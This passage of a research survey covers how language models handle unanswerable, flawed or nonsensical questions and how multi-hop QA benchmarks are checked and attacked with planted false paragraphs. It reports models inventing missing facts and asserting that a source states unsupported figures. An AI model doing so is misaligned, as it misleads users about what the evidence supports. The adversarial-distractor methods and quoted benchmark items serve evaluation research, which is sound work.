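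The researchers then varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP, a set of maths word problems altered to be unanswerable. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers trains models to answer everything. The Tülu result fits that explanation, but the 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and raising o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

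Both kinds of model improved when their system prompt, the standing instructions they receive before the user's question, listed the situations that call for abstention. Recall rose with little loss of precision, so some of the failures came from the models' default behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can make up for weak reasoning about uncertainty.

### Scores of later models

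Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three commercial models from late 2025 to compare them with a small model they had trained to abstain. They used one AbstentionBench dataset for each reason. Each table cell gives abstention recall, then precision, in per cent.

| Reason (dataset) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown (Known Unknowns) | 100 / 88.5 | 95.7 / 91.7 | 82.6 / 86.4 |
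| Underspecified intent (BBQ) | 100 / 78.5 | 84.3 / 87.8 | 96.1 / 98.0 |
| Stale (FreshQA) | 73.2 / 77.4 | 35.7 / 76.9 | 19.6 / 100 |
| Underspecified context (UMWP) | 62.3 / 100 | 67.9 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 |
| False premise (QAQA) | 55.6 / 83.3 | 59.3 / 74.4 | 66.7 / 87.8 |
| Subjective (KUQ, controversial) | 85.7 / 100 | 92.9 / 92.9 | 100 / 100 |

The UMWP row is the clearest evidence that the problem persisted after the 2024 models. All three models solved at least 95% of the answerable maths problems and never abstained on any of them, but they failed to abstain on about a third of the unanswerable problems.

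The low FreshQA scores are harder to interpret. AbstentionBench labels a question stale if its answer changed between October and December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those labels, a model trained on later text could know the new answer and lose credit for giving it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which abstained least on FreshQA, were also the most accurate on its other questions.

The samples were small too. The percentages are consistent with about 100 questions from each of four datasets, roughly half unanswerable, so one reply changes recall by about two points. The subjective set seems to have had only 14 unanswerable questions and four answerable ones. Gemini 3's precision there was 100%, which means it never abstained on an answerable question, yet Pan and colleagues attribute its 50% accuracy to severe over-abstention.

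### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues normally graded only a reasoning model's final answer. When they also showed the judge the reasoning trace, the text written before the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. The models had often expressed doubt in the trace and then given a definite answer. But including the traces also lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a real gap.

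Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied the mismatch in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset, SUM, contains competition maths problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information or adding unrealistic conditions. The prompt told the models to assume nothing beyond the problem and to reply "I don't know" if it lacked information. Even with this instruction, the models abstained on between 16.9% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and 54.2% (Qwen3-14B) of 284 unanswerable problems.

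In some failures, the model invented an answer. When one problem asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement, the model made up a $9.99 handling charge. In other failures, the model never finished. Given a problem with an undefined operation, one model kept writing that information might be missing and trying another interpretation until it used up its 10,000 tokens. Most of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's failures were unfinished answers, which made up 55.3% of its responses, compared with 27.8% for invented answers.

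Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised during their reasoning that a problem was unanswerable. They interrupted the reasoning, for example at the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. For more than half of the problems that a model had failed to finish, it could correctly reply "I don't know" when interrupted. The same was true for a notable share of the problems to which a model had invented an answer. At each interruption, the researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. But this request reveals that the problem is flawed, so it tests whether a model can find a flaw it has been told about.

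They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. For most models, the probe was more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning, so the activations do carry information about answerability. Some of that information may just reflect doubts the model had already written down.

When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted a note into the model's reasoning. They used it to warn the model of signs that information was missing and to tell it to say "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything unstated. Abstention rose to between 60.9% and 78.2%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Some of the gain may have occurred because the model was following the note, which nearly provides the correct response.

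Dynasor-CoT, which Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, gives no such hint, so it provides better evidence that a model notices when it cannot answer a question. It asks for intermediate answers and stops the model once it has given the same one three times in a row. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate from 21.1% to 56.3%, so without early stopping the model had often reached "I don't know" and then kept reasoning. However, accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 62.7%, and early stopping also produced more invented answers. "Err knowingly" therefore describes the unfinished runs better than the invented answers.

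### When the question supplies the missing fact

Tests that delete information put nothing in its place, but in practice a user, a search result or another program may give the model a fact that the source doesn't support. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) illustrates the difference with a passage about the Normans. A model asked how many settlements they controlled replies that the passage does not say. When it is told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and is asked for the total population, it answers 4,800.

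For the main experiment, Madiraju added an unsupported premise to the questions in GSM8K word problems. Some premises gave a number the model could calculate with, and others were useless for the calculation. One problem, about a person called Jones, asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. With the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information. With the premise that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

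Four models, with about 2 to 26 billion parameters, each received 150 questions of every type. Madiraju counted a reply as flagged if it stated that the question could not be answered from the information given, and as answered if it gave an answer. A reply could be both. The table shows the results for questions whose premise was about a person in the problem.

| Model | Flagged: unusable premise | Flagged: usable premise | Answered: unusable premise | Answered: usable premise |
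|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Premises about someone who was not in the problem produced the same pattern. Overall, models flagged usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than unusable ones and answered problems containing them 9 to 37 points more often. Every difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The larger model in each family had a smaller gap in flagging, but the gap remained in every model.

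Whether a model flags a missing fact also depends on how the question presents it. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-E2B flagged the gap 86.7% of the time when the question asked about the missing fact, but 48.7% when the question asserted it. On SQuAD, its rates were 94.7% and 52.7%. The two Qwen models flagged nearly everything on SQuAD in both forms, so the evidence for this effect beyond maths comes from one small model.

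A model can therefore do well on the shortened problems in AbstentionBench and still calculate with an unsupported number. Whether this is a mistake depends on the task. When someone says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", working out $42 is a normal way to treat a hypothetical, and the main experiment did not tell the models to reject premises from the question. Madiraju makes this objection and concludes only that checking depends heavily on whether usable material is present. A test could show a failure to verify only if it told the model to rely on the source alone. However, some replies claimed that "the passage states" the invented figure, which goes beyond hypothetical reasoning.

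Another of Madiraju's experiments avoids the objection because it used numbers that were actually wrong. Madiraju deleted or altered one intermediate value in a worked solution and had Gemma-4-E2B continue from there. When the edit came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion and 34.5% of the time after an alteration. It flagged only 34% of the altered values, although it could have checked them against the problem.

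A program scored the replies by looking for set phrases. A check of 40 replies exposed a faulty rule for counting answers, which had missed 21.3% of the replies with usable premises and 4.0% of those with unusable ones. Madiraju corrected the rule and rescored all the replies, but 40 replies are too few to rule out other scoring errors. The experiment has no results for the leading models of 2026.

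Madiraju tried to fix the problem by having Gemma-4-E2B label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and correct rejection of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. The AbstentionBench system prompt had helped, so the effect of such instructions seems to depend on the wording, the model or both.

When the same four models judged worked solutions, they accepted between 78% and 99% of those with a missing step. Accepting these can be reasonable, since the instructions asked only whether the answer followed and a reader can often infer the step. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact and 4.7% of those missing a step. The smaller models flagged both kinds of flaw about equally often. How often a model accepts made-up premises when answering therefore does not predict which flaws it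 will miss when judging solutions.

### Nonsensical questions

BullshitBench consists of questions that no additional information would make answerable. Gostev, in *bullshit benchmark*, says it measures whether models challenge nonsensical prompts instead of confidently answering them. The second version has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms and sound plausible. A question in this style might be how to adjust a company's tax return for the viscosity of its invoices.

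Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance, and their grades agree about 80% of the time. Arena, Gostev's organisation, publishes the share of replies graded as clear pushback. The table lists results from eight developers.

| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67% |
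| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

These results predate the current leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Much of the spread in scores is recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's score then rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's rose to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro but fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

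Larger models tended to do better, unlike in AbstentionBench, but there were big exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered scores in several model families. This agrees with AbstentionBench, which tested older models on a different kind of question.

A model gets no credit for noticing a problem if it then answers as though the question made sense. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that this scoring mixes up the ability to detect nonsense with a blunt style of reply. As evidence, it reports correlations above 0.95 between a model's score and how often its grades match those of a top scorer. These correlations add little support, because matching the grades of a model that pushes back on nine out of ten questions is nearly the same as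 scoring well.

The objection is sound, because a reply that identifies the flaw and then offers a charitable interpretation has detected the nonsense. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Gostev groups such replies with full acceptance because they still accommodate the question. That grouping makes sense if the worry is that users will act on the rest of the answer. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models respond to nonsense than of how often they recognise it.

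### Over-abstention and answerable controls

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Such a model would also get perfect recall on unanswerable questions, meaning the share of them it declines, in any other test. An auditor therefore also needs answerable questions, preferably in matched pairs with the unanswerable ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It pairs each task on which the agent should act with one that differs in a single detail and on which the agent should abstain. An agent that voices doubts but still carries out the critical action does not count as abstaining.

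In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models with matched pairs of questions. Their 194 multiple-choice questions come from research papers on the Arctic. One version of each question offers the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Every model answered both versions three times, without access to the papers. The last column below is approximate, calculated from the abstention rates and overall accuracy that Wilcox and colleagues report.

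| Model | Abstained, correct answer offered | Abstained, correct answer removed | Right when it answered, correct answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
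| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on about three quarters of the questions that had no correct option, but it also abstained on 63% of the questions when the correct answer was included. The higher rate alone would therefore overstate how well it recognises questions it cannot answer. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

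A small increase in abstentions doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores the options. The models answered from memory, so one that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain on both versions. Astra's abstentions look selective, since it was right on about 92% of the questions it answered. Claude Sonnet 5 declined nearly half the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined few.

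Astra's abstention rate still rose by only 11 points when the correct option was removed, although it had picked that option on about 34% of the questions. On most of those questions, it seems to have chosen a wrong option instead. The multiple-choice format may encourage this, because the question can be read as a request for the closest match.

Some of the answer labels may also be wrong. Language models wrote and screened the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them.

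## Checking that a multi-hop question needs more than one step

A question written from two facts may not require both to answer, depending on which other paragraphs the model is given and what it learned in training. In the standard form of HotpotQA, each question comes with the two gold paragraphs its author worked from and eight others that a search program chose because they shared words with the question. If a model can find the answer in one gold paragraph alone, its score is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

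### Three ways to skip a step

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve at Lomako, in the Congo, protects. One gold paragraph names the animal as the bonobo. The other describes the bonobo and gives its earlier name, "pygmy chimpanzee", after the words "formerly called". The bonobo is the bridge entity, and a reader is supposed to need it to get from the reserve to the old name. A model can skip that step in three ways:

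- Entity type: only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can go straight there and look for a name.
- Word overlap: "former name" in the question resembles "formerly called" in the answer sentence, so a model can match the two without reading about the reserve.
- Memory: a model trained on Wikipedia may know the answer without reading any of the paragraphs.

An auditor can block the first two by adding paragraphs about other animals that have changed their names. Memory is harder to deal with because it varies from model to model. A model that recalls both facts and combines them is also doing real multi-hop reasoning, though not over the text supplied.

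### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

The simplest check uses a model that cannot combine paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to read the question with each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

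That doesn't mean two thirds of the questions need only one paragraph, since a model can also guess between two or three names of the right type. But people did nearly as well with a paragraph missing. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without the gold paragraph that lacked the answer.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as the bonobo question did, and 26 contained a redundant part. One of those 26 asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the shipbuilding description is unnecessary. Eight questions asked for a single fact, and four had faulty or ambiguous answers.

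Questions that compare two things were better tests of multi-step reasoning. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on those that clearly needed both facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

Replacing the distractors helped less than it first seemed to. When the researchers chose as distractors the eight paragraphs that the model rated most likely to contain the answer, its score fell to 46.8. But after training on distractors chosen the same way, the model scored 60.1, still without combining any paragraphs.

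### Splitting the supporting facts

A single-paragraph model can show that a dataset contains shortcuts, but not whether a more capable model uses them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a probe that can check this for any model. DiRe stands for "disconnected reasoning", which means answering without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

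One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. The probe runs the model on the question twice, each time with a different one of these paragraphs removed, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is still India, the model did not need both paragraphs. It may have picked India because no other paragraph dates a country's independence.

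The probe tries every way of dividing a question's n supporting facts into two groups. This gives 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions, which is one for two facts and seven for four. If any division yields the correct answer, the probe counts the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but by this measure only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler network from 2018. The shortened inputs could have confused XLNet, so Trivedi and colleagues repeated the probe after training it on 1% and 5% of the probe's examples, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same on the probe as on the ordinary questions, as expected if the probe works.

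They then made the probe a harder test by also asking the model whether the paragraphs were sufficient to answer the question. Each question came in three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lacked one of them. They also removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version so that models couldn't identify it by its length. A model got credit for its answer only if it judged sufficiency correctly in all three versions. The score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7 F1. The new test reduced disconnected reasoning more than AddDoc, an earlier method that adds misleading paragraphs.

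### Asking the sub-questions

Another way to find a skipped step is to ask the model about that step directly. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions. A program proposed the sub-questions and their answers, and annotators checked and corrected them.

One original question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film it was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The sentence with the answer mentions Guns N' Roses and 1999, so the model could have found the year by matching words.

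Three leading systems of the time failed at least one sub-question in 49.8% to 60.4% of the cases where they had answered the full question correctly. Some of these failures came from strict marking, which rejected "1986 to 2013" when the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". Accepting near matches lowered the failure rates to about 38% to 49%.

Not all of these failures are evidence of a shortcut. The second sub-question already includes the bridge entity and has the same answer as the full question, so skipping the first step cannot explain a wrong answer to it. Sensitivity to wording is a more likely cause, especially for systems trained on longer questions. Cases in which a model missed only the first sub-question are stronger evidence of a shortcut. With near matches accepted, these made up 22% to 25% of each system's correct answers.

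### Removing the documents

Asking a model the questions without any paragraphs checks for memorised answers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models this way in *LastingBench*. GPT-4o gave the exact answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions, and the others to between 26% and 39%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because many of HotpotQA's comparison questions have only two possible answers.

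*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, uses a filter that reduces the effect of lucky guesses. Three models from two developers attempted all 1,604 questions without the files, with instructions to abstain if unsure. The filter flagged a question only if at least two models answered it correctly.

A model that can answer a question from memory may still use the paragraphs when they are provided. To test this, Fang and colleagues rewrote the questions to contradict the originals, left the paragraphs unchanged and allowed the reply "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had answered slightly more questions from memory. A high score without the paragraphs therefore shows that a test is compromised, but not how much a particular model relies on memory when the paragraphs are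 provided.

They also rewrote the evidence so that it supported a false answer, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars". Most models did worse on the revised questions, and the largest drop on HotpotQA was 30%, for DeepSeek-V3. They rewrote only the passages that a program had identified as evidence, so contradictions with the rest of the text may have caused some errors.

### Building questions from dependent steps

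These checks find faults after someone has written the questions. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent the faults by building multi-hop questions from single-hop ones. They assumed that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps then succeeds with probability p^k, while jumping to the last step succeeds with probability r however long the question is, so a good question needs r to be below p^k. For example, if p is 0.8 and there are four steps, working through them succeeds 41% of the time, and a model that can guess the last step half the time does better by skipping the others.

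The procedure joins two questions when the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Two filters then check that both steps are needed. For the first question, Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to answer without any paragraph and dropped the question if it did well. For the second, they blanked out the bridge entity, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the model the right paragraph along with nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, they usually dropped the question. About three quarters of the first questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second ones did.

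They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps, which crowdworkers rewrote in natural English. Each of the 24,814 questions comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors contain answers to other single-hop questions, so a model cannot rule them out by the kind of text alone. The training and test questions share no single-hop question, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph.

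The table compares F1 scores on the two datasets, with equal amounts of training data for the models.

| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Model trained on the DiRe probe | 68.8 | 37.8 |

Both the filtering and the separation of training from test data mattered. Without the filters, the single-paragraph model scored 59.2 on MuSiQue. With an ordinary random split instead of that separation, it scored 85.1, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5.

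MuSiQue still has shortcuts. One model design scored 47.3 on the full task and 37.8 on the DiRe probe, so disconnected reasoning could account for much of its performance. Another model, which explicitly worked through the steps, fell from 57.9 F1 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, while a model that answered in a single pass stayed near 42 at every length. Under the incentive argument, we would expect a flat score like this from a model that jumps to the last step.

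A second version of the dataset pairs each question with an unanswerable copy. To make the copy, Trivedi and colleagues picked one step at random and removed every paragraph containing that step's answer. The question's wording is the same in both, so it gives no clue to which one is answerable, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. A model that only searches for a plausible final sentence cannot detect that an earlier step is missing. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 F1, and the step-by-step model's fell from 49.0 to 32.2.

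One of the researchers checked 50 of these items and agreed with the answerability label on 45, so a perfect score may not be possible. The gaps can also be larger than the phrases and sentences deleted in SufficientFacts. For example, removing every paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma would probably also remove the one about his successor.

### Real political claims

The questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, like the claims in HoVer, are artificial. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) introduces PolitiHop, a dataset of claims that people actually made, built from 500 articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In each article, annotators marked sets of sentences that were enough to reach a verdict of true, half-true or false. A single sentence was enough for only 24.8% of the claims, compared with 83.2% in FEVER.

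The number of evidence sentences doesn't show how many reasoning steps a claim needs, though. The instructions asked annotators to summarize the whole article and give as much evidence as possible, which encourages long evidence sets. One claim says that 20 million Chinese people converted to Islam after learning that the coronavirus does not affect Muslims. A reader can combine two dates from the article to see that the video offered as proof was online in May 2019, before the outbreak was first reported that December. But the article also states directly that Muslims are not immune.

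On PolitiHop, Ostrowski and colleagues compared BERT, which encoded each sentence separately, with Transformer-XH, which passes information between sentences. With the same training, BERT had a macro F1 score of 57.8 on the verdicts and Transformer-XH had 57.3. Transformer-XH both got the verdict right and found a full set of evidence for 24.5% of claims, compared with 23.5% for BERT. As with the single-paragraph model on HotpotQA, the small difference could mean that many claims don't require combining sentences or that Transformer-XH was bad at combining them. The test set has only 200 claims, 149 of them false, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

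PolitiHop also shows how hard it is to label insufficient information in real cases. Annotators could at first choose a "not enough evidence" label, but they rarely used it and disagreed about when it applied, so the researchers replaced it with one of the three verdicts.

### When the model already knows the facts

MuSiQue's filters removed questions that 2021 models could answer without the text, but later models can answer some of the remaining questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026), which tests a search method, reports that without documents GPT-4o-mini gave the exact answer to 13.1% of MuSiQue questions and GPT-5 to 25.0%. GPT-5 also often supplied bridge entities that the search had not found. MuSiQue is still harder to answer from memory than HotpotQA. *GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as nearly solved and reports that a Gemini model with no documents was competitive on it but did much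 worse on MuSiQue.

Facts that a model already knows undermine the single-paragraph and DiRe checks. A model that knows when the Cold War began can connect that year to the paragraph about India, but the DiRe probe still classifies the answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2020, when it affected fewer questions. An auditor can still use both checks on questions where the model can't answer the missing step without documents.

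Asking the sub-questions separately helps locate a model's error. If the model answers both correctly but still gets the full question wrong, the problem is in combining the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work on this "compositionality gap", including evidence that a model can retrieve the bridge entity internally and then fail to use it.

To test two-hop recall without letting models use memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts. When they did not write out any steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. A failure with invented facts may therefore reflect how the model learned them rather than a general inability to combine facts.

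The alternative is to combine real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Each template had enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. The models had to reply immediately, although some prompts added a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which improved the results.

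| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Some errors may also have occurred because the model lacked one of the facts.

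Supplying the facts removes that doubt. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for each step in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly. Much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, failed a similar test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026). The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Most of the models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They were at least 99% accurate when the prompt stated the year directly, so they could read the facts but could not chain them without writing out the intermediate step.

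## Adding false reasoning paths and scoring each step

As in the bonobo question, a model can skip the first step of a HotpotQA question when no other paragraph contains a competing answer. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, read 50 questions with a bridge entity and found 26 in which a model could locate the answer by matching words. They and later researchers added competing answers, first by altering real paragraphs and then by having a language model write a whole false reasoning path from the question to a wrong answer.

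### AddDoc, an attack on the models of 2019

Jiang and Bansal's program, AddDoc, builds a fake paragraph from a real one. One example question asks where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. One gold paragraph names the employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without working out who employed Warrier.

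AddDoc copies the paragraph containing the answer and replaces "Mumbai" with a similar word, "Delhi". That change alone would contradict the correct answer by moving Warrier's employer to Delhi, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with a random title from the dataset, "Valencia Street Circuit". The new paragraph describes an Indian technology company of that name with its headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". It matches the question's wording as well as the original does, but nothing connects it to Warrier. AddDoc then adds another paragraph that mentions the borrowed title, so that a model cannot learn to reject any title that appears only once. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of the altered items and found no contradictions.

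A typical network of the time gave the exact answer to 42.3% of ordinary questions, but only 26.7% when four fake paragraphs were added for each paragraph containing the answer. In 96.3% of one network's new errors, the answer included text from a fake. Training on similar fakes raised the typical network's score under attack to 37.7%, but the score fell to 34.1% when Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fakes. After training on fakes, a version that also learned to mark the supporting sentences did almost as well under attack (44.7%) as on ordinary questions (45.1%).

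### Building a complete false path

Five years later, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tried the AddDoc attack on 2,000 questions in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* and found that it did not lower the scores of language models. Llama-2-13B's F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 53.9 to 54.6, while Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0. They attribute this to AddDoc paragraphs sharing words with the question but having no link to the other paragraphs. The shared words were enough to mislead networks that relied on word matching, but the language models relied on it less. The language models still took other shortcuts, since Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1 on the DiRe probe, which withholds a supporting paragraph.

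Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote distractors in linked pairs. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the question. The researchers used the hand-checked sub-questions by Tang and colleagues. The first asks which arena hosted the team's home games, and the second asks how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée can seat.
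2. Pick a detail. A parser finds what the first sub-question asks for, "arena", and leaves it alone. It then picks a modifier of something else, here "home".
3. Change the detail. RoBERTa suggests words that would fit the gap, and a filter keeps those that are plausible but different enough in meaning. "Home" becomes "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
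4. Write the paragraphs. GPT-4 receives the altered first sub-question and the second one with the arena's name blanked out. It invents an answer to each and writes a paragraph around it.

In this case, the first fake paragraph places the Maineiacs' playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. The real paragraphs lead to the Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. Both paths lead to an answer, and only the word "home" distinguishes the correct one. The fakes replace existing distractors, so the model still receives ten paragraphs.

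The distinction can be very subtle. A playoff game can also be a home game, so a careful reader might wonder whether the Maple Leaf Arena counts. To check for outright contradictions, Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 items in which they had changed an ordinary word and discarded 13. They also read 100 of the 547 items with a changed name and found no contradictions.

In a user study, five people answered 49 of the questions. They saw only the relevant sentences, real and fake, and chose from four or five options. On average they got 70.6% right. Pooling their answers raised this to 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Two of the five participants flagged a contradiction in each of five questions, and the researchers agreed that one of those questions contained a contradiction.

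Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fakes are not a problem for people. The study supports this only weakly, because nobody answered the same questions without the fakes. The 70.6% could reflect the fakes, the difficulty of the questions or tired participants. It also can't serve as a baseline for the models, which had to read ten full paragraphs and write an answer.

### How much the false paths lowered scores

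The table shows F1 without and with the fake paragraphs. The starting scores differ between columns because each column covers different questions. Longformer is an older type of model that the researchers trained on HotpotQA.

| Model | Two fakes | Four fakes | Relative drop, four fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 → 36.5 | 40.9 → 26.1 | 36% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 43.4 | 37% |
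| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 72.7 → 51.3 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 78.5 → 43.1 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 → 79.9 | 91.1 → 77.0 | 15% |
| Longformer | 81.0 → 66.1 | 85.1 → 50.7 | 40% |

The performance loss of "up to 45%" in the paper's abstract is GPT-3.5's result with four fake paragraphs. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, lost about a third as much, even though it had written the fake paragraphs, but its result covers only 250 questions. Having the two Llama models answer several times and keeping the most common answer reduced their losses by only 2 to 3 points.

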